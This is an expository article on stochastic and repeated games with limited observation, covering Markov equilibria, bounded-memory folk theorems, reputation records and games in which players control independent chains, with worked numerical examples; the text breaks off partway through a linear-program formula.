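# Limited Observation in Repeated and Stochastic Games

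## States, observations and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. The participants, called players, can be people, firms or states. They often interact over a long time, as when the same shops compete every week or the same fleets fish the same waters every season. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice in every period. In a stochastic game, conditions change between periods, partly by chance and partly because of the players' actions. For example, a price war this week leaves warehouses emptier next week.

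Shapley (1953) defined stochastic games in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. In its standard version, all players see the current state and all past actions. Real players rarely have this much information. A shop cannot see a competitor's inventory, and fishing crews do not know exactly how many fish remain. An equilibrium is, roughly, a set of plans from which no player gains by deviating alone, and players who see less may reach a different one. Which missing observations change equilibrium play, and in which direction?

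### The model

Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* lists the ingredients of a stochastic game: a set of players, a set of states, the actions available to each player in each state, a payoff rᵢ(z, a) to player i when the players take actions a in state z, and a probability p(z′ | z, a) that the next state is z′.

Play starts in a state z₁ that every player knows. The players choose their actions simultaneously and then see what the others chose. Each player receives a payoff, and the next state z₂ is drawn from the distribution p(· | z₁, a₁), where a₁ lists the actions of all the players. The players see z₂ and choose again. By period n, they all know the history (z₁, a₁, z₂, a₂, …, zₙ) of states and actions.

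Later payoffs usually count for less. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a player values a stream of payoffs at r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + … and tries to maximize its expected value. A patient player has a δ near 1. The lecture notes *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2015) relate δ to the interest rate r by δ = 1/(1 + r), and to the discount rate that mathematicians prefer by λ = 1 − δ. Mathematicians often multiply the sum by λ, which turns it into a weighted average of the payoffs per period.

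A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state, so the transition probabilities are irrelevant and the players face the same payoff function in every period. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, also set the discount factor δ to zero in this reduction, which fits the short-sighted learners they consider. The usual repeated game keeps δ above zero so that future payoffs matter to the players' current choices.

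A "state" can be a shared state, which is common to all the players, like the condition of a fishery, or an own state, which belongs to one player, like a firm's inventory. We can combine the shared state and every player's own state into a single list, z. The distinction between them then matters only when some players can't see the whole list.

### Two examples

The pricing example comes from Yang (2015), *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts*. Several firms sell the same product. Each firm's own state is its inventory, possibly together with its unit cost, and its action is a price. The demand each firm faces is random and depends on its own price and the other firms' prices. A firm can sell only what it has, so if it starts the week with s units, faces demand D and receives q new units, it starts the next week with s − min(s, D)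 + q. A low price this week therefore uses up stock that the firm could have sold next week.

Suppose one of two competing firms has a full warehouse. If its manager knows that the rival has two units left, the firm may earn more by keeping its price up and waiting for the rival to run out. If the rival is overstocked too, waiting probably loses sales. A manager who cannot tell the two cases apart has to pick one price for both.

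The other example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two players and two actions, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defecting yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect and get 0, though each would get 2 if both cooperated. If the game is repeated, each player can cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later period. A player who defects first gains 1 in that period but loses 2 in every period after it, so a patient enough player will not defect. This threat works only if the other player notices the defection.

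### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan: for every history that could arise, it gives an action, or a set of probabilities with which to choose among actions. A profile of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own expected payoff by switching to another strategy while the rest keep theirs. Writing Uᵢ for player i's expected discounted payoff, σᵢ for that player's strategy and σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's, the condition is

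Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − ε for every alternative σᵢ′ and every player i,

with ε = 0. If the inequality holds for some small positive ε, the profile is an ε-equilibrium: someone may have a better plan, but the improvement is worth at most ε.

In a Nash equilibrium, players can make threats that they would not want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules these out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Many equilibria still remain, because players may condition their actions on anything in the history, even if it is irrelevant.

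A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, not on how the players reached it. Some writers also let it depend on the date, and call it stationary if it does not. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of Markov strategies that are best replies to one another from every state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, defend the concept partly on practical grounds, since it leaves fewer equilibria and fewer parameters to estimate. They also appeal to the principle that "bygones are bygones", meaning that if two histories leave the players with equivalent future choices and preferences, the players should behave the same way after both. Shapley proved that such equilibria exist for two players with opposed interests. For the general case, Ozdaglar and colleagues cite Fink's 1964 theorem that any stochastic game with finitely many players,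 states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

In the pricing game, a Markov strategy sets a firm's price based on current inventories, regardless of whether there was a price war last month. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a Markov strategy cannot depend on whether the other player has defected.

Even a Markov strategy can be complicated when it depends on the full state. If five firms each have ten possible inventory levels, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and a firm that observes them all needs a price for each one, whereas a firm that observes only its own inventory needs ten prices. Yang describes equilibria of the fully observed game as hard to compute and requiring a high degree of coordination, so there is some reason to hope that the missing observations do not matter much.

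### What a player sees

An observation map is a function from the true situation to what a player sees of it. In Yang's version, the true situation is the population distribution, the share of the other players in each own state. The map can range from returning the symbol 0 for every distribution, so that the player learns nothing about the others, to returning the distribution itself. A map that reported only the rivals' average inventory, or only whether any of them had sold out, would lie between these extremes.

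Another map describes what the player learns after the period's play, when there are actions to observe as well as states. Yang requires that the player be able to work out the earlier observation from the later one, so that new information neither contradicts nor erases the old. The player's strategy can then depend only on their own past states and actions, their past observations, and their current state and observation.

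A deterministic observation map cannot represent noisy observations, which are common. The more general object in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) is the partially observable stochastic game. It adds to the standard model a set of possible observations for each player and a probability Z(o | z′, a) that the players together receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after the actions a have led to the state z′. The probability is joint because observations can be related, as when two fleets read the same survey of the fish stock instead of each running its own.

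Players may be unable to observe each other's states, past play, or a shared state, and researchers have largely treated these as separate problems.

In some games, players see each other's actions but not each other's states. For example, a firm may see its rivals' prices but not how much stock they hold. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) studies games of this kind. Each player's payoffs change over time according to a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The chains are independent across players, and each player sees only their own. Since everyone sees all actions, a player's actions can reveal information about their state, as when a sudden discount may suggest that a firm's warehouse is full.

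In the reverse case, players know the state but not past play. In *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023), all players see the state at the start of each period but learn about one another's actions only through a public signal. A player's private history consists of the states, the signals and that player's own actions. How much this ignorance lowers a player's payoff can depend on how the players evaluate a long future. Renault works through a game called the Big Match that shows why.

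The Big Match is a zero-sum game in which, each period, player 1 either stops the game or lets it run, while player 2 chooses left or right. If player 1 stops, player 1 gets 1 in that period and every later one if player 2 chose left, and 0 in all those periods if player 2 chose right. If player 1 lets the game run, player 1 gets 0 against left and 1 against right for that period only, and they play again. For every discount factor, the value of the game to player 1 is 1/2, and player 1 can guarantee it with a stationary strategy, which needs no record of player 2's moves. A stronger requirement is a single strategy that guarantees an average of nearly 1/2 in every sufficiently long game, even when player 1 doesn't know how long the game will be. Blackwell and Ferguson found such a strategy in 1968. Player 1 counts player 2's past lefts and rights, and stops with a probability that rises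 as the number of lefts increases relative to the number of rights. A player 1 who never sees player 2's moves cannot keep this count, and Renault notes that no strategy then gives the stronger guarantee, although the discounted values are still 1/2.

Fishing fleets that can watch each other's boats but cannot count the fish do not know a state they share. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) models this with a public signal about the state at the start of each period. Sorin explains that when everyone knows the current state, the standard method can treat the rest of the game as a new game starting from that state and solve it period by period. This method no longer works in its usual form when some player does not know the state.

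The kinds of ignorance can also occur together. *On values of repeated games with signals* (2014) uses the general model of Mertens, Sorin and Zamir, in which each period's draw produces the next state and a signal for each player. These signals may reveal any amount of information about states and actions.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Players who cannot see something can still hold a belief about it, which is a probability for each possibility. When evidence arrives, they can revise the belief using Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

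Suppose two fleets see each other's fishing but not the stock, and both believe the stock is healthy with probability 0.8. They fish heavily. A healthy stock stays healthy with probability 0.75, and a depleted one stays depleted, so the probability of a healthy stock falls to 0.6. A public survey is then released. Its result is "good" with probability 0.8 if the stock is healthy and 0.3 if it is depleted. The probability of a healthy stock and a good result is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and that of a depleted stock and a good result is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. After a good result, the fleets should therefore believe the stock is healthy with probability 0.48/0.60 = 0.8, the same as their initial belief. After a bad result, that probability is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3.

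Both fleets saw the same actions and the same survey, so they hold the same belief, and the period-by-period method can be used again. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) constructs a stochastic game in which the state is this belief, the payoff is the expected payoff under it, and Bayes' rule determines the transitions. Both fleets can see the state of this new game, but it has infinitely many possible states, one for every probability between 0 and 1, whereas the original game had two hidden ones.

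Private information is harder to handle. The fleets could revise their belief without knowing anything about each other's strategy, because they saw what the other did and knew how fishing affects the stock. A firm that tries to infer a rival's inventory from the rival's price needs to know something about the rival's strategy, since a discount is evidence of a full warehouse only if overstocked firms discount more than others. That strategy may also depend on what the rival expects the firm to infer. Even a firm that sees nothing of its rivals can learn something from its own inventory, which partly reflects the prices they charged. Yang therefore lets players update their beliefs about others' states from their own.

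Beliefs also affect how far the principle that bygones are bygones can be applied. Maskin and Tirole quote an objection by Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose that one side in a negotiation has a stationary strategy of demanding 50% of the surplus, but demands 60% for seventeen periods in a row. Under the stationary strategy, the other side still expects a demand of 50%, as if it had learned nothing. Maskin and Tirole are sympathetic, but reply that the objection is really about players who are unsure of each other's preferences. The right concept for that case is Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which beliefs about the other player change with that player's behavior. This seems right, though the "current state" may then have to include the players' beliefs, and so a good deal of the past.

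### Common knowledge

What players know about each other's knowledge also matters. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late but thinks that nobody else has. The fact becomes common knowledge only when one student says it aloud.

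Announcing something everyone already knows can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not their own, so both know that someone is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. A lone messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped their own at the first ring, so each diner now infers that they must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have inferred anything from the other's failure to move at the first ring.

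Most of the standard theory treats what players observe as common knowledge. Maskin and Tirole, for instance, take the whole history to be common knowledge at the start of every period. If two firms secretly learned each other's inventories, both would know the full state, but it would not be common knowledge. This matters because a firm's best price depends on what its rival expects it to charge, and so on what the rival thinks the firm knows. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) handles this by splitting each player's information into common and private parts. In a very large population, however, common knowledge can replace observation. Yang points out that if all the players know the initial population distribution and the rule everyone follows, they can work out the distribution in every later period before the game begins.

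## When players can ignore past play, and what they lose

A player who uses a Markov strategy ignores how play reached the current state. Whether the player loses anything by doing so depends on what the other players do.

### Why the past can drop out

Suppose that everyone except player i uses a stationary Markov strategy. In state z, the others then choose each combination of actions a₋ᵢ with a known probability σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | z). If player i takes action aᵢ, the expected payoff this period is

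R(z, aᵢ) = Σ σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | z) rᵢ(z, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

and the next state is z′ with probability

P(z′ | z, aᵢ) = Σ σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | z) p(z′ | z, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over a₋ᵢ. The history appears in neither formula. Player i therefore faces a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with only one player.

With finitely many states and actions and δ below 1, exactly one function V satisfies the Bellman equation

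V(z) = max over aᵢ of [R(z, aᵢ) + δ Σ P(z′ | z, aᵢ) V(z′)]

in every state, where the sum runs over z′. No strategy can earn more than V(z) from state z, however much of the history it uses. To see this, imagine that player i plays in any way at all for n periods and then receives V of the state reached, suitably discounted. For n = 1, the equation limits the total to V(z). Applying the same limit one period at a time, working backward, gives the same bound for every n. The payoffs that player i would really get after period n differ from V by a bounded amount with weight δⁿ, so the difference vanishes as n grows. A player who always takes a maximizing action for the current state earns exactly V(z). That rule is a Markov strategy, so player i has a Markov best reply.

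In the pricing game, a firm whose rival looks only at current inventories gains nothing by remembering last month's price war. But if the rival punishes every discount with a month of low prices, the firm needs to remember whether it has recently offered one, because its future sales depend on it. Maskin and Tirole call it "bootstrapping" when each player conditions on something only because the others do. Such equilibria can exist alongside the Markov ones and can be much better for the players.

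### One round of memory

Markov strategies in a repeated game cannot react to past play, so today's action has no effect on what the others do tomorrow, and each player maximizes today's payoff. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) point out in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* that the only Markov equilibria of a repeated game are sequences of equilibria of the one-period game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore always defect.

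A single round of memory is enough to change this. Suppose each player cooperates in the first round, and afterwards cooperates only if both did so in the previous round. Continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 0 in every later round, because mutual defection then repeats forever. Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. The threat to defect is also credible. After any outcome other than mutual cooperation, the other player will defect, so cooperating alone would lower a player's payoff by 1 in that round and change nothing later. More memory would not lower the threshold, since permanent defection is the worst punishment available.

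The weakness of this rule is that one slip ends cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift is more forgiving. A player repeats the last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or −1, which amounts to cooperating whenever both players did the same thing in the previous round. Suppose player 1 defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | Cooperate only if both just did | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
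| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | D, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, D | C, C |
| 5 | D, D | C, C |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a deliberate defector gets 3 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, while a cooperator gets 2 in both rounds. Cooperation therefore requires 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2. In the punishment round, both players want to defect because cooperating alone would lower a player's payoff by 1 and delay the return to cooperation by a round.

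The players need more patience, but they recover from mistakes. If each player accidentally does the opposite of what they intended in 1% of rounds, players using win-stay, lose-shift intend to cooperate in about 98% of rounds in the long run. With the less forgiving rule, they intend to cooperate in only about 0.5% of rounds, because cooperation restarts only if both players accidentally cooperate in the same round.

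Win-stay, lose-shift fails in some prisoner's dilemmas. If the payoff from defecting against a cooperator were 4 or more instead of 3, losing one round of cooperation would not deter a player with δ below 1 from defecting. The players would need a longer punishment, and they would have to remember how far into it they were.

### Longer but limited memory

The folk theorem usually assumes that players remember all past play. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, show that remembering one round can be enough if the players have a rich set of actions. Players can then record the past through tiny variations in their actions. For example, a firm could charge $10.01 instead of $10.00 to record that its rival had once undercut it. With only a few actions, players cannot do this, and one round of memory may support no efficient outcome, however patient they are.

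Simply remembering more rounds does not solve the problem. In *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (2011), Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian give an example in which two players in a prisoner's dilemma alternate between (C, D) and (D, C). With the payoffs used here, each averages 1 per round. They plan to defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern, but they remember only the last M rounds. Suppose the oldest round they remember breaks the pattern and all the later ones fit it. Under their plan, both should now defect. But if it would have been player 1's turn to cooperate, player 1 can cooperate anyway. The result is (C, D), which fits the pattern, and the break drops out of memory, so the players go back to alternating. Player 1 gets −1 in this round, followed by 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which is better than 0 forever if δ is above 1/3.

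Letting the players resume the pattern after such a history only moves the problem back a round, because the other player then has a reason to restore the pattern one round earlier. If we keep repeating this fix, we end up with a strategy that never punishes anyone.

The solution is to start each cycle with a signal that no player can fake alone. The players play at least two rounds of (C, C), then at least one of (D, D), before moving to a mix of outcomes that gives the payoffs they want. They continue the cycle only if they remember its opening and every outcome since then matches the cycle. Otherwise they play (D, D) until that is all they remember, then restart the cycle. One player can change (D, D) to (C, D) or (D, C), but never to (C, C), so a deviator cannot end the punishment early. Barlo and colleagues compare these signals to rituals. If the cycle is long and the players are patient,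 the signals hardly affect average payoffs.

With three or more players, the group must also work out who deviated, since deviations by different players could produce the same outcome. The proof then uses a different signal for each player's punishment. The result is a folk theorem for limited memory. For any ε above 0, there is a memory length M with which sufficiently patient players can get within ε of any feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. With more than two players, the theorem also requires that the feasible payoffs vary in enough independent directions. M depends on ε, but not on the target payoffs or the discount factor. The published version, Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2016), *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, also lets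 players randomize their punishments, which can lower the minmax payoff and so extend the range of payoffs they can sustain.

Players may still reach these payoffs if they can remember past play at a cost. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) proves a folk theorem for two players who can randomize, as the cost of memory approaches zero.

Having a shorter memory than one's opponents is more dangerous. According to *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, players with long recall can coordinate their actions in ways that an opponent with shorter recall cannot detect, and so push that opponent's payoff below the minmax level for independent play.

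### When small shocks favor Markov play

These results make it unclear why economists so often assume Markov strategies. Bhaskar and colleagues offer a reason based on memory and illustrate it with a game between a chain store and a series of potential competitors.

In each period, a new entrant decides whether to enter the store's market. If it enters, the store either accommodates it or fights, and fighting is costly. Each entrant plays once and sees only the previous period's outcome, while the store plays forever and sees everything. In some equilibria, this short memory deters entry. The store fights entry half the time, which makes entrants indifferent about entering. Entrants come in more often after an accommodation than otherwise, by just enough to make the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating.

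These equilibria depend on players being exactly indifferent between actions. The store fights with the same probability whatever happened last period, so an entrant has no reason to act on what it saw. If each player's payoff also includes a small random shock each period, which only that player sees, exact indifference almost never occurs. The next entrant will see only today's outcome, so the store's best response to entry today does not depend on what happened yesterday. Today's entrant can work this out, so it ignores yesterday's outcome too. Since the same is true of every entrant, fighting deters nobody. If the shocks are small enough, the store always accommodates and every entrant comes in.

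The general theorem covers games in which only one player moves at a time and every player, except possibly one, lives for a limited time and cannot see far into the past. An equilibrium is purifiable if the game with small, independent private shocks has an equilibrium close to it. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that only Markov equilibria are purifiable in these games. For any past event that does not affect payoffs, there is a last player who could react to it. This player has no reason to react because nobody will react later, and so neither does the player before. The argument resembles the backward induction that *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes for a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Players defect in the last round whatever has happened, so they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start.

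Limited memory is a less restrictive assumption than it sounds, because a long-lived firm is a succession of managers or owners. A retiring owner could tell the buyer about past play, but Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that this would not help. If the firm is worth more after some histories, the owner will always report a history that raises the price.

The assumption that only one player moves at a time matters more. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players move simultaneously, the rule "cooperate only if both players cooperated last round" survives small shocks. After a defection, each player defects because they expect the other to defect in the same round. When δ is above 1/3, following the rule is strictly better than breaking it in every case. The chain store's choice can't be supported by such an expectation, because it sees the entrant's move before choosing its own.

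The result also depends on what players see of the past, and seeing less can make cooperation possible. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a sequence of people who each choose whether to pay 1 so that the previous person receives 2. If each person sees exactly what the last two did, the theorem applies and nobody gives. If each sees only how many of the last two gave, they can sustain giving with the rule "give only if both did". Someone who sees a count of one does not know which of the two refused. If they believe it was the more recent one, they refuse too, because the next person would still see a count of one after their gift and would give them nothing back. Had they known that the more recent person gave, they would have wanted to give as well, and the earlier refusal would have gone unpunished.

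Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the case for Markov equilibrium is stronger for investment, entry and exit decisions than for pricing. Firms often invest, enter and exit one after another and in public view, so the theorem may apply. They set prices closer together in time, often without seeing each other's choices first, which makes the Markov assumption less compelling.

Maskin and Tirole offer a more general defense, arguing that Markov strategies are the simplest behavior consistent with rationality and that "minor causes should have minor effects". This is a reasonable starting point, but a past betrayal is not minor if everyone expects it to end cooperation. Players who ignore payoff-irrelevant history can still sometimes cooperate. Bhaskar and colleagues note that when players alternate moves, the prisoner's dilemma has a cooperative Markov equilibrium for some payoffs, because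 the other player's standing action is part of the current state.

Whether a strategy is Markov also depends on what counts as a state. If we add a variable that records whether anyone has ever defected, the trigger strategy becomes Markov. Maskin and Tirole's definition excludes such a variable because it does not affect payoffs directly. However, Bhaskar and colleagues show that even in the chain-store game, a permanent public record of this kind can support deterrence that survives small shocks, so the practical question is whether such a record exists.

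### Strangers with records

Records matter most when people rarely meet the same partner twice. Suppose members of a very large population meet at random, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and part. The victim of a defection can't retaliate, and nobody else knows about it. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) notes that a continuum of players cannot sustain cooperation with so little information.

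Seeing only what a partner did last time may be enough to sustain cooperation. With the payoffs used here, defecting gains 1 whatever the partner does, and a partner's cooperation is worth 3. Suppose everyone cooperates with a partner who cooperated last time, and cooperates with probability 1 − 1/(3δ) with one who defected. For δ = 0.9, this probability is about 0.63. A defection gains 1 today but lowers the next partner's probability of cooperating by 1/(3δ), which reduces the defector's discounted future payoff by δ × 3 × 1/(3δ) = 1. Players are therefore always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to follow the rule.

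This example has the two main properties of the equilibrium in Takahashi (2010), *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*: players ignore their own past actions, and they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. The indifference is also a weakness, because the result fails if there is even a tiny cost of looking up a partner's record, as Awaya (2014) points out in *Community enforcement with observation costs*.

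Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, test the idea in another way, by adding a few people who follow fixed habits rather than maximizing their payoffs. Before each match, a player sees a random sample of the partner's past actions. This record now helps predict what the partner will do, which removes the indifference. The payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The gain from defecting is g against a cooperator and l against a defector.

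If g is larger than l, everyone defects in the only perfect equilibrium in which players act on the partner's sample alone. An equilibrium is perfect here if it remains approximately an equilibrium when a few habitual players are present. When g is larger than l, defection is most tempting against people with good records, because they are likely to cooperate. Someone who always defects therefore gets more cooperation than someone with a better record, and does better.

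If g is smaller than l, players who see at least two past actions can sustain cooperation. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, they defect with a probability that balances the immediate gain against the damage to their own record. With only one observation, cooperation also requires that g be no more than 1. The prisoner's dilemma used here has g = l = 1/2, which is on the boundary. Raising the payoff from exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 3.2 means players can sustain only defection, while lowering the exploited player's payoff from −1 to −1.2 instead makes cooperation possible.

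Heller and Mohlin also vary what the players see in each past interaction. With at least two observations, the conditions for cooperation are:

| What the player sees | Cooperation possible if |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | g < l |
| Both players' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| Only whether both cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| The partner's action, but only against cooperators | Always |

More information about past play can prevent cooperation. With g = 2.5 and l = 3, players can cooperate if they see only the partner's actions, but not if they also see what the partner's opponents did. Deterring defection in this game requires severe reactions to bad records, so most people who defected against a cooperator were reacting to that person's record. Someone who defected against a defector is then a more worrying partner than someone who defected against a cooperator, and players punish the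 wrong people. Hiding what the partner did to defectors avoids this problem, because players can then punish a likely defector without damaging their own records.

Clark and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Their players leave the population at random, records contain errors, and in equilibrium each player must strictly prefer the prescribed action. A record that reflects both a player's own actions and those of past partners can show whether a defection was justified. Long-lived players with fairly accurate records of this kind can sustain any action that gives more than the minmax payoff. They cooperate when both partners have good standing and defect otherwise.

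A record of a player's own actions alone is much less useful, because it forces players to penalize every defection equally. Clark and colleagues also require that matched partners never play one equilibrium of their encounter when another would be better for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population can then approach full cooperation if l exceeds g by enough, or if l exceeds g at all and the gain from defecting is small. Otherwise, there is no cooperation. When the gain is large, cooperation requires some players whose records lead them to cooperate even with partners who are about to defect. Without these "supercooperators", too many players would end up defecting permanently.

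### Which equilibrium players learn

All these results describe what players can sustain. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium, and the theorems do not determine which equilibrium players will reach. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study this question for players who remember the last L public signals. They treat this list as the current state, which turns the repeated game into a stochastic game with finitely many states.

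Each player in their model has a belief about the others' strategies and plays an approximate best reply to it. From time to time, players test their beliefs against noisy observations and replace any that fail. They also occasionally replace beliefs that pass, but less often when they are doing well. The player with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to disturb the current outcome. When such experiments and testing errors become very rare, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest payoff as high as possible. (The learning rule can also weight players' payoffs differently, and thus favor some of them.)

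Wang and Wu prove that longer recall never reduces this lowest payoff when it is calculated from the players' own beliefs. A player who remembers L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one, so every approximate equilibrium available with shorter recall is still available. The result holds only approximately for actual payoffs, because the players' beliefs can be slightly wrong.

In a market where firms choose how much to produce, higher payoffs mean collusion. Wang and Wu show that suitable learning settings always lead to collusion if recall is long enough, the firms are patient and the signals are accurate. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than the lowest profit any firm would make in the one-period equilibrium. Identical firms can get as close as they like to the highest profit available when all produce the same amount.

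This does not show that real pricing algorithms will collude. The procedure requires firms to know the structure of the game, update their beliefs on a common schedule and repeatedly restart play to collect data. It also becomes unwieldy as memory grows. With ten possible signals and five rounds of recall, a strategy must specify an action for each of 100,000 full histories.

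## Players who see only their own state

The Markov strategies discussed so far depend on the whole current state, which every player can see. Suppose instead that each player sees only their own state, not the other players' states or actions. Players would normally have to form beliefs about what they cannot see, but they can avoid this if their states change independently of one another.

### Separate chains

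Write sᵢ and aᵢ for player i's own state and action, and s and a for the lists of everyone's states and actions. The players control separate Markov chains if

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ),

where the product runs over all the players. Player i's next state then depends only on i's own current state and action, plus luck that nobody else shares. The others matter to player i only through the payoff rᵢ(s, a), which can depend on everyone's states and actions.

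The pricing game does not fit this description, because a rival's discount reduces a firm's sales and so changes the firm's inventory. Etesami (2022), in *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains*, gives an example that does. Each household has a solar panel or wind turbine and a battery that holds up to C units of energy. A household that starts the day with s units, uses a and generates g starts the next day with min{C, g + max(s − a, 0)}. It buys any shortfall at a price that depends on total demand, so the other households affect its bill but not its stored energy. The households must also live far enough apart to have unrelated weather.

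A stationary strategy πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ) now gives the probability that player i takes each action in each of its own states. If all players use stationary strategies and their states are independent in one period, their states are also independent in the next, because each player's next state depends only on that player's own state and action. Player i therefore learns nothing about the others' states from its own.

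Each chain also settles into a long-run pattern. If player j spends a share νⱼ(sⱼ) of the time in state sⱼ, then the share of periods in which j is in that state and takes action aⱼ is

xⱼ(sⱼ, aⱼ) = νⱼ(sⱼ) πⱼ(aⱼ | sⱼ).

The list of these shares is player j's occupation measure. Player i's long-run average payoff is the sum of rᵢ(s, a) ∏ xⱼ(sⱼ, aⱼ) over all combinations of states and actions. In own state sᵢ, the average payoff from action aᵢ is therefore

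Rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ rᵢ(s, a) ∏ xⱼ(sⱼ, aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the others' states and actions and the product over the other players. Player i needs to know how often the others are in each state, but not where they are now. This works even with a single opponent, so there is no need for a crowd whose differences average out.

This approach requires players to care about their long-run average payoff. A player who discounts the future also cares about the early periods, when the others' states may be far from their long-run frequencies. The chains also must not move in fixed cycles. If two players' states each alternate between high and low, they are both high either half the time or never, rather than the quarter of the time that multiplying their frequencies would give. Etesami rules this out by assuming that, under any stationary strategy, the influence of the starting state fades by at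 least a fixed proportion each period.

### Two transmitters

Two transmitters share a radio frequency. In any period, each has a good channel with probability 0.6, independently of the other. Sending reduces a transmitter's payoff by 1, and adds 3 only if its own channel is good and the other transmitter is silent. Staying silent gives a payoff of 0.

Suppose each transmitter sees only its own channel. Sending on a bad channel always loses 1, so neither transmitter sends on one. Each therefore sends at most 60% of the time, so sending on a good channel earns the other an average of at least 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. In the only equilibrium, both send whenever their own channel is good, and each averages 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 a period.

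Now suppose both players can see both channels before they act. With probability 0.24, a given player's channel is the only good one, and that player sends and earns 2. If both channels are good, each player would like to send only if the other does not. In the symmetric equilibrium, each then sends with probability 2/3, so sending is worth 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0, the same as staying silent. Each player averages 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. Players who see only their own channel also earn 0.48 from the periods in which only theirs is good, but they collide and lose 1 each in the 36% of periods in which both are good.

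If only player 1 can see both channels, and both players know this, player 2 still sends whenever their own channel is good. Player 1 knows player 2 will do this and gives way when both channels are good, so player 2 earns 2 in every period when their own channel is good.

| Who sees both channels | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Player 1 only | 0.48 | 1.20 |
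| Both | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When only player 1 can see the other player's state, player 1 gains 0.36 and player 2 gains 1.08. If player 2 can then see player 1's state too, and they play the symmetric equilibrium, player 2 loses 0.72. Player 2 had benefited from not seeing player 1's state because player 2 was then certain to send whenever its channel was good, and player 1 had to adjust to that.

The result in this example depends on the channels being independent. Suppose each channel is still good 60% of the time, but both are good in 50% of periods. A transmitter with a good channel should then expect the other's to be good with probability 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. If the other sends on every good channel, sending earns an expected 3 × 1/6 − 1 = −0.5, so staying silent is better.

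### The best reply as a linear program

A player can choose an occupation measure directly, instead of a strategy, as long as the chain can produce it. The requirement is that the player enters each state as often as they leave it. For every own state s′, the balance equation is

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

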